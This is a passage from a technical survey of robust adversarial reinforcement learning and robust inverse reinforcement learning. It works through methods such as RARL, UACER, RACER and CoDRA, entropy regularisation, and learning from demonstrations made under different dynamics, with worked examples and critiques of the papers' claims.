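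Without such a bound, the sweeps may not converge, even for a single decision-maker. Suppose there are two states with no rewards, so their true values are 0. The first state leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. A network with one weight w assigns them the values w and 2w. With γ = 0.9, a sweep gives both states a target of 1.8w. The least-squares fit to these targets sets the new weight to 1.08w, so the weight grows by 8 per cent per sweep, without limit. This happens even though the exact sweep is a contraction, because fitting the network increases the largest error by more than the sweep reduces it.

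Training two players with neural networks creates further gaps between theory and practice. The set of policies that a network can represent is usually not convex, so the max-min may be lower than the min-max. Policy iteration for takeovers assumes an exact best reply in every round, while network training takes only a few gradient steps. Tessler and colleagues add that a small change in the adversary's policy can greatly change the learner's best reply. They acknowledge that convergence is no longer guaranteed and call the deep method a heuristic.

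### More critics

Recent work concentrates on making training more stable. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, concentrate on the critic. Their base algorithm is soft actor-critic, which gives the actor an entropy bonus and trains two critics, using the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating returns. UACER gives each player five critics with different initial weights and activation functions, and combines their estimates as

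Q(s, a) = mean + β × standard deviation.

The factor β starts at 1 and falls to about 0.19 by the end of training. Early on, each player therefore favours actions on which its critics disagree, and gathers the data that would settle the disagreement. Using the lowest estimate instead steers players away from actions they know little about.

Wu and colleagues tested UACER on four tasks with five random starts each. They built it on QARL, a 2024 method by Aryaman Reddi and colleagues that starts the adversary at a high temperature and then lowers it, so the adversary is erratic at first and becomes more rational. After training, they froze each learner and trained a new adversary against it. This is a better test than changing a few masses, although the new adversary is also a network and may miss the worst attack.

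UACER had the highest return on all four tasks. On a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, it averaged 335, compared with 111 for QARL and 107 for RARL. The Langevin method and CAT, which strengthens the adversary on a fixed schedule, both scored 0 on that task. When Wu and colleagues removed one component at a time, performance dropped most without the weighted combination of estimates. In trials with two to ten critics, the gains levelled off at about five.

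The accompanying theory is less convincing. Wu and colleagues present UACER as inheriting convergence to a Nash equilibrium from RARL and related methods, but Pinto and colleagues never proved that RARL converges. Wu and colleagues' theorem assumes that every critic is unbiased, and its proof treats the average of five unbiased estimates as if it had no error. The proof also lets β fall to its minimum of 0.15 as training gets longer, but UACER's formula gives 0.19 at the end of a run of any length.

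### Restraining the adversary

The 2026 paper from the same group, which presents a method called RACER, changes the adversary's reward to

−(r + R(s)),

where the risk R(s) is positive when the robot is close to failure, for example when its torso is too low. The adversary pays for keeping the robot in such states, so it eases off when the robot is about to fall and attacks when the robot is steady. On a walking task, weakening the attacks in risky states gave higher and less variable returns than ignoring the risk. Strengthening the attacks there made training very unstable.

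RACER also penalises disagreement between soft actor-critic's two critics, because always taking the lower of two very different estimates makes the target too low. The evidence for this penalty is weak. Penalty weights of 0.0001 and 0.01 gave better average returns than no penalty on all four tasks, but 0.001 gave worse returns on all four. With five runs per setting and large variation between them, this pattern looks more like noise than a real optimum.

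The two papers share two tasks and have identical baseline results there, so their scores against a freshly trained adversary are comparable:

| Method | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 268 ± 52 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 293 ± 42 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 310 ± 27 |
| UACER | 342 ± 8 | 313 ± 30 |

The 2025 paper labels the figures after the ± sign as standard errors, while the 2026 paper labels the same figures as standard deviations. They must be standard deviations. On the pole-balancing task, where returns range from 0 to 500, QARL's result is 111 ± 189. If 189 were the standard error over five runs, the standard deviation would be about 420, which is impossible for returns in that range.

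On Walker-Run, UACER's lead over the older methods is large compared with the variation between runs. On Cheetah-Run, its lead of 20 over QARL is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 23. UACER scores higher than RACER on both shared tasks, but Wu and colleagues don't compare the two methods.

### Cost-to-disturbance ratios

Lee and Lee restrain the adversary by using their ratio of total cost to total squared force as the objective. They train on the logarithm of this ratio, so the adversary's update follows the relative increase in cost minus the relative increase in squared force. The learner's update keeps its usual direction and changes only in size.

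They compared their method, CoDRA, with six others, using the same networks and 20 random starts for each. The tests applied a constant sideways force or changed the masses, with no adversary present. On a double pendulum, where a fall ends the run, CoDRA had the lowest average cost at every force. At a force of 4, its cost was 2.63 and the pendulum fell in 8 per cent of runs. The next best method, RARL, had a cost of 5.13, and with all the other methods in the main comparison the pendulum fell in at least 54 per cent of runs. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5, the difference was much smaller, with a cost of 7.29 for CoDRA and 8.01 for RARL.

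One of the six alternatives trained the learner with random pushes on the same part of the pendulum, which answers a question the original RARL experiments left open. On the double pendulum, it beat RARL and every other alternative when the test force was 2 or less, and in eight of the nine mass combinations. Its average cost over the nine combinations, 1.28, was not significantly different from CoDRA's 0.89. Random pushes therefore provided much of the benefit, but they did not keep the cost low under stronger forces.

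CoDRA lost its advantage on a single pendulum. Without disturbance, its cost was 1.91, compared with 0.61 for plain DDPG and 0.59 for RARL. Tessler and colleagues' methods did even worse, with costs of 4.24 for takeover and 8.17 for blending. Those methods had improved returns without perturbation on other robots, but the improvement doesn't extend to this task. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary matters most where an unrestrained one would cause failures the learner cannot recover from.

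### Learning from recorded games

Another way to avoid an unstable contest between the players is to train on recorded games, as Tang and colleagues do with a sequence model. They start from the decision transformer, which learns to predict a player's action from the state and the return that followed. To get good play, the user asks for an action that goes with a high return. This can fail in a game because a high recorded return may be due to an adversary's mistake.

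Tang and colleagues therefore replace the recorded returns with estimates of worst-case value before they train the transformer. One network estimates the stage-game entries. A second approximates the minimum over the adversary's replies, using a regression that penalises overestimates far more than underestimates, which pulls the fit towards the lowest values in the data. A third reverses the penalty to approximate the maximum over the learner's actions.

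The data consisted of 100,000 games in which both players moved at random, which was enough to cover every possible sequence of moves. Real records would rarely be so complete, and the minimum can be taken only over replies that appear in the data. The five test games had only two or three stages, so the results show that the correction works in principle, but not that it would work for a robot.

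### Giving up the zero-sum payoff

In RACER, the two payoffs no longer add up to zero, because only the adversary is penalised for risk. CoDRA also departs from a zero-sum game, though less obviously. The learner's actions influence which states occur, and therefore how strongly the adversary perturbs the environment, but Lee and Lee leave this effect out of the learner's update. In practice, the learner minimises the cost while the adversary maximises the ratio.

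Designers have good practical reasons to give the adversary a reward other than the negative of the agent's. A humanoid robot learns nothing from further pushes once it has fallen, so a designer may want an adversary that attacks only when the robot could still recover. In driving, an adversary that gains whenever the car loses reward can do well by constantly holding up traffic. If the aim is to prepare the car for collisions, it makes more sense to reward the adversary for collisions and penalize it for each intervention, which leads to rare, well-timed attacks.

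But the learner's score against such an adversary is no longer a guarantee. In the two-route problem with p = 0.2, the zero-sum adversary uses its turns at S to send the walker to the ledge, where the walker's value is 5.4, instead of the path, where it is 7.02. If the adversary receives a penalty of 2 whenever the walker stands on the ledge, it does better by sending the walker to the path, and the walker's average return from S rises to 6.32. The walker's true worst-case return is still 6.03, because the penalty doesn't apply to a real disturbance.

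General-sum games, in which the players' payoffs need not sum to zero, also lose some convenient properties of zero-sum games. Different equilibria can give the learner different returns, and pairing one player's policy from one equilibrium with the other player's policy from a different equilibrium need not produce an equilibrium. A designer can still train the learner against a restrained adversary, then freeze it and test it against an unrestrained one, as Wu and colleagues do.

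### Which results can be compared

Few of these results are directly comparable, except those on the two tasks that RACER and UACER share. Kamalaruban and colleagues built on the code of Tessler and colleagues and reran the latter's blending method, so that comparison is fair apart from the unequal tuning. Lee and Lee ran all their baselines themselves, but on two pendulums with their own cost function. RARL's original results used a different learning algorithm from all the later ones.

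Results also vary between set-ups. In the 2025 experiments, the Langevin method scored below plain RARL against a fresh adversary on three of the four tasks, although it was designed to improve on such training.

The RRLS benchmark by Zouitine and colleagues should make comparisons easier. It offers six simulated robot tasks with fixed uncertainty sets, so different methods can be tested on the same ranges of physical quantities. The 2025 and 2026 methods described here have no published results on it, so their ranking outside their developers' own tests is unknown.

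### Robustness without an adversary

Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine argued in 2021 that a learner can become robust without an explicit adversary. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, they proved that an ordinary entropy bonus protects against certain changes in the rewards and the dynamics.

The result for rewards is easiest to see in a single decision with n actions. Let an adversary replace the rewards r(a) with r̃(a), subject to the limit

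(1/n) Σ_a exp( (r(a) − r̃(a))/τ ) ≤ 1.

The adversary does most harm by lowering the reward of each action by τ log(nπ(a)), which takes most from the actions the learner favours and adds to the ones it avoids. The learner's worst-case reward is then

Σ_a π(a) r(a) + τ H(π) − τ log n.

Apart from the constant τ log n, this is the entropy-regularised objective. With two actions and τ = 1, a learner that always picks the same action can lose 0.69, while one that chooses between them with equal probability loses nothing.

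For changes in the dynamics, the entropy objective is only a lower bound, and it uses a different reward. Take a task with T steps, positive rewards and no discounting. For finitely many states and actions, and with the constants written out, the bound is

log V(π, P̃) ≥ log T + E[ Σ_t ( (1/T) log r(s_t, a_t) + H(P₀(· | s_t, a_t)) + H(π(· | s_t)) ) ] − ε,

where V(π, P̃) is the return under the changed dynamics P̃, and the average on the right uses the training dynamics P₀. The bound holds for every P̃ that satisfies

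E[ Σ_t log Σ_a,s′ P₀(s′ | s_t, a)/P̃(s′ | s_t, a) ] ≤ ε.

A change in the dynamics uses a lot of this budget if it makes a normally likely outcome rare. The proof rewrites the return under P̃ as a weighted average over runs under P₀ and uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal with nothing in the way, then placed an obstacle on the route. A policy trained without an entropy bonus kept running into the obstacle, while one trained with the bonus had learned several routes and often got past. They present entropy regularisation as a simple robust method with a proof, but don't claim it is the best one.

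Soft actor-critic normally maximises the reward r plus an entropy bonus, but the proof's bound for changed dynamics requires log r in place of r, which favours steady rewards. For example, an even chance of 1 or 9 has a higher average than a certain 4, but a lower average logarithm. The budget also depends on which states the policy visits, so the guarantees for two policies may cover different sets of environments.

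The bound can also be extremely loose. If P₀ is deterministic and there are two actions, ε must be at least T log 2 for the set to include even the training environment. For a deterministic policy over 100 steps, this divides the guaranteed return by 2¹⁰⁰.

In experiments, adversarial methods have done modestly better than an entropy bonus alone. Kamalaruban and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with a Langevin-trained adversarial method on robots with changed masses, and the adversarial method did better on every robot except the walker. In the recent comparisons, RARL, QARL and UACER all build on soft actor-critic, so their learners get the entropy bonus in addition to training against an adversary.

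In the two-route problem, an entropy bonus improves the worst-case return less than training against an adversary does. A walker trained without an adversary or an entropy bonus takes the ledge, and its worst-case return is 4.86 when it is then exposed to takeovers at p = 0.2. With the bonus, it sometimes takes the long route by chance, and its worst-case return is 5.04 at a temperature of 1, 5.06 at 1.5 and 5.01 at 2. A walker trained against the takeover adversary gets 6.03. The entropy bonus makes the walker vary its route, but without an adversary the walker can't learn that a wrong step lowers its return more on the ledge than on the path.

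## Learning from demonstrations made under other dynamics

In all the games so far, the learner's reward was specified in advance. For a task such as driving, a good reward function is hard to write down, but many people can demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and the learner then optimises this reward in its own environment.

Most methods for learning from demonstrations assume that the expert and the learner face the same environment. Viano and colleagues consider the case where the environments differ, as when a car learns from demonstrations on another car with different technical characteristics. Let T^E be the expert's transition function and T^L the learner's. The environments are otherwise identical, including the true reward, but the learner knows neither this reward nor T^E. Viano and colleagues treat the expert's environment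 as the learner's environment with an adversary in it.

### Matching the expert's visits

Behaviour alone never determines the reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning therefore selects a policy first, the one with the most entropy among all policies that visit each state as often as the expert does. It then finds a reward for which this policy is the soft optimum.

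*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses another game to justify maximizing entropy. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the highest-entropy prediction has the lowest expected log loss. "Causal" means that each action depends only on present and past states. An earlier version of the method lacked this condition. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the earlier version also rewarded the learner for randomness in the environment, which could draw the learner towards places where outcomes are unpredictable.

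The frequency of visits to a state s, with later visits discounted, is its occupancy:

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s)

If the reward R depends only on the state, a policy's return is Σ_s ρ(s)R(s)/(1 − γ). A learner that matches the expert's occupancy ρ_E therefore earns the expert's return, even if it never learns the true reward.

The learner maximises its discounted entropy subject to ρ_π = ρ_E. To enforce this constraint, the method gives each state an adjustable number θ(s), which acts as a reward. For any fixed θ, soft value iteration finds the best policy π. The method then updates

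θ(s) ← θ(s) − η ( ρ_π(s) − ρ_E(s) )

with a step size η. If the learner visits a state too often, the state's reward falls, and if it visits too rarely, the reward rises.

Viano and colleagues leave actions out of the reward because an action that suits the expert's environment may be wrong in the learner's. Matching both states and actions would also force the learner to copy the expert's policy exactly, but that policy generally leads to different states under different dynamics.

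### What a mismatch costs

Viano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-state example. From the start state, action a₁ leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a₂ leads to a bad state that gives a reward of −1. In the expert's environment, a₁ instead leads to the bad state with probability 0.1, which never happens in the learner's environment.

With γ = 0.9, the learner earns 9 by always choosing a₁. The expert also always chooses a₁, but it reaches the good state only 90 per cent of the time and earns 7.2. The standard method makes the learner match the expert's state visits, so the learner deliberately chooses a₂ one time in ten. It therefore also earns 7.2, which is 1.8 less than if it always chose a₁.

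The general bound comes from the same observation. A learner that matches the expert's visits earns what the expert earned, so its loss is the difference between the best returns in the two environments. Viano and colleagues show that

loss ≤ γ |R|max/(1 − γ)² × d(T^L, T^E),

where |R|max is the largest absolute reward and d is the largest L1 distance between the two next-state distributions for any state and action. They suggest using the bound to decide how accurate a simulator of the expert's environment must be. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires a distance below 0.011.

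They also call the bound tight, but the example supports only part of this claim. The distance in the example is 0.2, so the bound is 18, which is the whole range between the best and worst possible returns. The actual loss is γ/(1 − γ) times the distance, or 1.8. The loss is proportional to the distance, as in the bound, but it lacks the bound's second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this bound and extends it to small sets of demonstrations. A learner that sees only a few demonstrations is in effect watching an expert in an environment whose transition probabilities equal the observed frequencies. A mismatch can therefore arise even when the expert's and learner's environments are the same. For example, if an action has a one-in-ten chance of slipping and the expert uses it ten times, there is a 35 per cent chance that the data contain no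 slips.

Sometimes no policy can match how often the expert visits each state. Suppose a₁ can slip in the learner's environment but not in the expert's. The expert always reaches the good state, while the learner can reach it at most 90 per cent of the time. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) notes the same limitation for agents that imitate others with different dynamics.

Viano and colleagues present a condition on the rank of a matrix as necessary and sufficient for a match to exist, but it is only necessary, because it doesn't require the probabilities to be non-negative. In the reversed example, their equations have a solution, but it assigns a₁ a probability of 1.11 and a₂ a probability of −0.11.

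### Treating the expert's slips as takeovers

In the original example, the expert's visits look like those of a learner who always chooses a₁ but loses control one time in ten. The robust method uses this interpretation in general. It works as follows:

1. Choose a takeover probability p, and start with any rewards θ and any policies π for the learner and ν for the adversary.
2. Compute the occupancy ρ_mix of the mixed policy (1 − p)π + pν in the learner's environment.
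3. Update θ(s) ← θ(s) − η(ρ_mix(s) − ρ_E(s)).
4. Solve the takeover game for the new θ by soft value iteration, which gives new policies π and ν.
5. Repeat from step 2 until ρ_mix matches ρ_E, then output π alone.

The adversary therefore accounts for the expert's mishaps during training, and the learner acts without it afterwards.

The update is a step of gradient descent. Let F(θ) be the soft value of the takeover game with reward θ, and define

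D(θ) = F(θ) − Σ_s θ(s) ρ_E(s)/(1 − γ).

Changing θ slightly also changes both players' policies, but this has no first-order effect on F because each policy is already a best reply to the other. Only the direct effect of the reward remains, so

∂D/∂θ(s) = ( ρ_mix(s) − ρ_E(s) )/(1 − γ).

The step size absorbs the constant 1/(1 − γ).

In the three-state example, the adversary always chooses a₂. For p up to 0.1, matching the expert's visits requires (1 − p)π(a₁) = 0.9:

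| p | Learner's probability of a₁ | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard method) | 0.900 | 7.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.947 | 8.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.00 | 0 |

At p = 0.1, half the distance between the two environments, the loss disappears. (Strictly, it disappears only in the limit, because a softmax policy reaches a probability of 1 only as the difference in reward grows without bound.)

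The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard method. It infers a reward that ranks the two states correctly, with the good state given a reward 0.24 higher per step than the bad one. A learner that took the best action under this reward would also score 9. The standard method scores lower because it uses the soft policy, which reproduces the expert's slips.

The general guarantee for the robust method is weaker than the one for the standard method:

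loss ≤ |R|max/(1 − γ)² × ( γ d(T^L, T^E) + 2p ).

Viano and colleagues acknowledge this. The mixed policy matches the expert, but the learner acts on π alone, which can differ from the mixture by up to 2p in every state. Removing the adversary should raise the true return when the inferred reward is roughly right, as in the example, but the bound does not assume this, so it also allows for a lower return.

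The adversary also makes the reward harder to find. D is convex without the adversary, so gradient descent with small enough steps doesn't get stuck in a local minimum, but D may not be convex when F includes the adversary's minimum. Viano and colleagues argue that the robust problem has a unique solution, but their argument covers only one fixed transition function at a time.

A variant of the three-state example has two solutions. Suppose an expert reaches the first end state 52 per cent of the time and the second otherwise, and p = 0.1. If the first state has the higher reward, the learner heads for it with probability 0.578 and the adversary never does, which gives 0.9 × 0.578 = 0.52. If the second state has the higher reward, the learner heads for the first with probability 0.467 and the adversary always does, which gives 0.9 × 0.467 + 0.1 = 0.52. Both solutions match the expert perfectly,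 so the expert's behaviour doesn't determine which state has the higher reward. The outer loop can stop at either solution, depending on where it starts.

### Tests on grids

Viano and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and on Objectworld, a grid where the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. The agent can step in four directions, and a noise level of 0.1 means one step in ten takes it to a random cell instead. The expert's noise ranged from 0 to 0.2 and the learner's from 0 to 0.1. The adversary's share p took four values from 0.05 to 0.2. In Objectworld, a neural network represented the reward.

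The standard method did worse as the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's. The robust method's return stayed much closer to that of a learner that knew the true reward. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one, which Viano and colleagues attribute to the conservatism typical of robust training.

The method helped even with the random jumps, which the theory doesn't cover. Takeovers cannot reproduce these jumps because the agent's own moves reach only neighbouring cells. However, the main plots show the robust method with whichever p performed best. Choosing p this way requires the true reward, which a user of inverse reinforcement learning doesn't have.

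In a separate comparison with learner noise of 0.05, the return stayed steady until the expert's noise reached 0.10 with p = 0.05 and 0.15 with p = 0.1. Beyond these points, the return fell roughly linearly, as it did for the standard method from the start, so underestimating p prevents only part of the original loss. Overestimating p lowers the return slightly throughout, since p = 0.1 gave a lower return than p = 0.05 where both were large enough to keep it steady.

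Their practical advice is to estimate the expert's dynamics and set p to about half the distance from the learner's. They derive a different rule for the case in which no policy can match the expert:

p = max( 0, ( d(T^E, T^L) − d(T^E, T\*) )/4 ),

where T\* is the worst dynamics the adversary could mix in. This minimises part of an upper bound on the loss. Unless the expert's environment is closer to T\* than to the learner's environment, the rule sets p to 0 and gives back the standard method. It is also hard to apply, since T\* depends on the inferred reward and on p.

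In a final test, the agent moved continuously across a square and had to avoid a costly region in the middle. Viano and colleagues replaced soft value iteration with policy gradients for both players, and the robust method again did better on average than the standard one over five random starts. The noise in this environment always pulled the agent towards the costly region, so it acted much like an adversary, which suits the robust method.

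### What one expert cannot reveal

Explaining an expert's mishaps differs from learning what the expert values. In the two-route problem, an expert walker chooses the long route because it faces takeovers at p = 0.2. The learner's environment has no takeovers, so it could earn 8.1 by crossing the ledge.

The standard method copies the results of the expert's takeovers and earns 6.03. The robust method with p = 0.2 attributes them to the adversary and earns 6.48, but it always takes the long route to avoid a ledge that is now safe. The demonstrations don't show that the learner should cross, because the expert would also have gone around if the prize beyond the ledge had been 5 instead of 10. Even if the learner knew the expert's dynamics and the other two payoffs, it could conclude only that the prize was below 12.3.

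A second demonstration, from an environment without takeovers, would help because the expert crosses the ledge there, so the prize must be more than 8. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that two experts with the same reward and sufficiently different dynamics are enough for the inferred reward to transfer to any dynamics. It also gives a condition under which a reward inferred from one expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics.

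Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it matters which environments the expert gives them in. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose these environments. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss in the worst of the available environments shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, however many environments there are.

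In their experiments, Villin and colleagues needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. Their theory assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert is a soft optimiser with a known temperature. A robust method could still be useful when the expert can't be moved to another environment, which is the case Viano and colleagues consider.

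*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, some ambiguities in the reward make transfer impossible to guarantee. Suppose an action slips one time in ten. An expert who gets 1 for every attempt and an expert who gets 10 for every slip have the same average reward, so they behave identically. If the slips stop, only the first expert still has a reason to take the action. Requiring the reward to depend only on the current state rules out this ambiguity, but not the one in the ledge example.

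Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a slightly wrong model of how the expert turns preferences into behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. This is compatible with the proportional bound of Viano and colleagues, which limits the loss in return, not the error in the reward. A learner can match the expert's visits and earn a good return even if the reward it inferred is badly wrong, but it may fail when it uses that reward elsewhere.

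Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, has a similar problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the classifier's output depends on how often the learner and the expert visit each state, and therefore on the training dynamics, so a learner that reuses this output as a reward can fail in a new environment. A later variant is designed to separate the reward from the dynamics. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that whether this works depends on the rank of a matrix derived from the dynamics.

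### Robust imitation without a reward

Several recent methods make imitation robust without using a reward function. In *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, Agrawal, Jain and Alvi (2025) use demonstrations from one environment to minimise the imitation error under the worst transition function in an uncertainty set. They show how to compute this objective from the demonstrations without further access to any environment. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) sets up a similar game, in which the adversary chooses dynamics within a fixed distance of the original dynamics and the learner chooses among policies indexed by a latent variable.

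For Viano and colleagues, the adversary helps explain demonstrations from an unfamiliar environment, while in these methods it represents the environments the learner may encounter later. It searches for states where the learner departs from the expert, such as those that rarely occur in the demonstrations.

A small imitation error doesn't guarantee a good return when the dynamics change. An expert walker who has never faced takeovers crosses the ledge. A learner that copies this expert perfectly in every state has zero imitation error under any dynamics, so the adversary can't increase it. But with takeovers at p = 0.2, the long route has a better worst-case return than the ledge. Robust imitation helps the learner keep doing what the expert did, which is useful only while the expert's choices remain good.

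Directly copying actions has also done badly when the learner's body differs from the expert's. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) changed the limb lengths and joint ranges of simulated robots so that the learner could not move exactly like the expert. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions, performed poorly throughout. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) used demonstrations from a half-cheetah with a torso half the normal length. Its method, which compares states in a learned space meant to reflect the environment's dynamics, did better than several alternatives.
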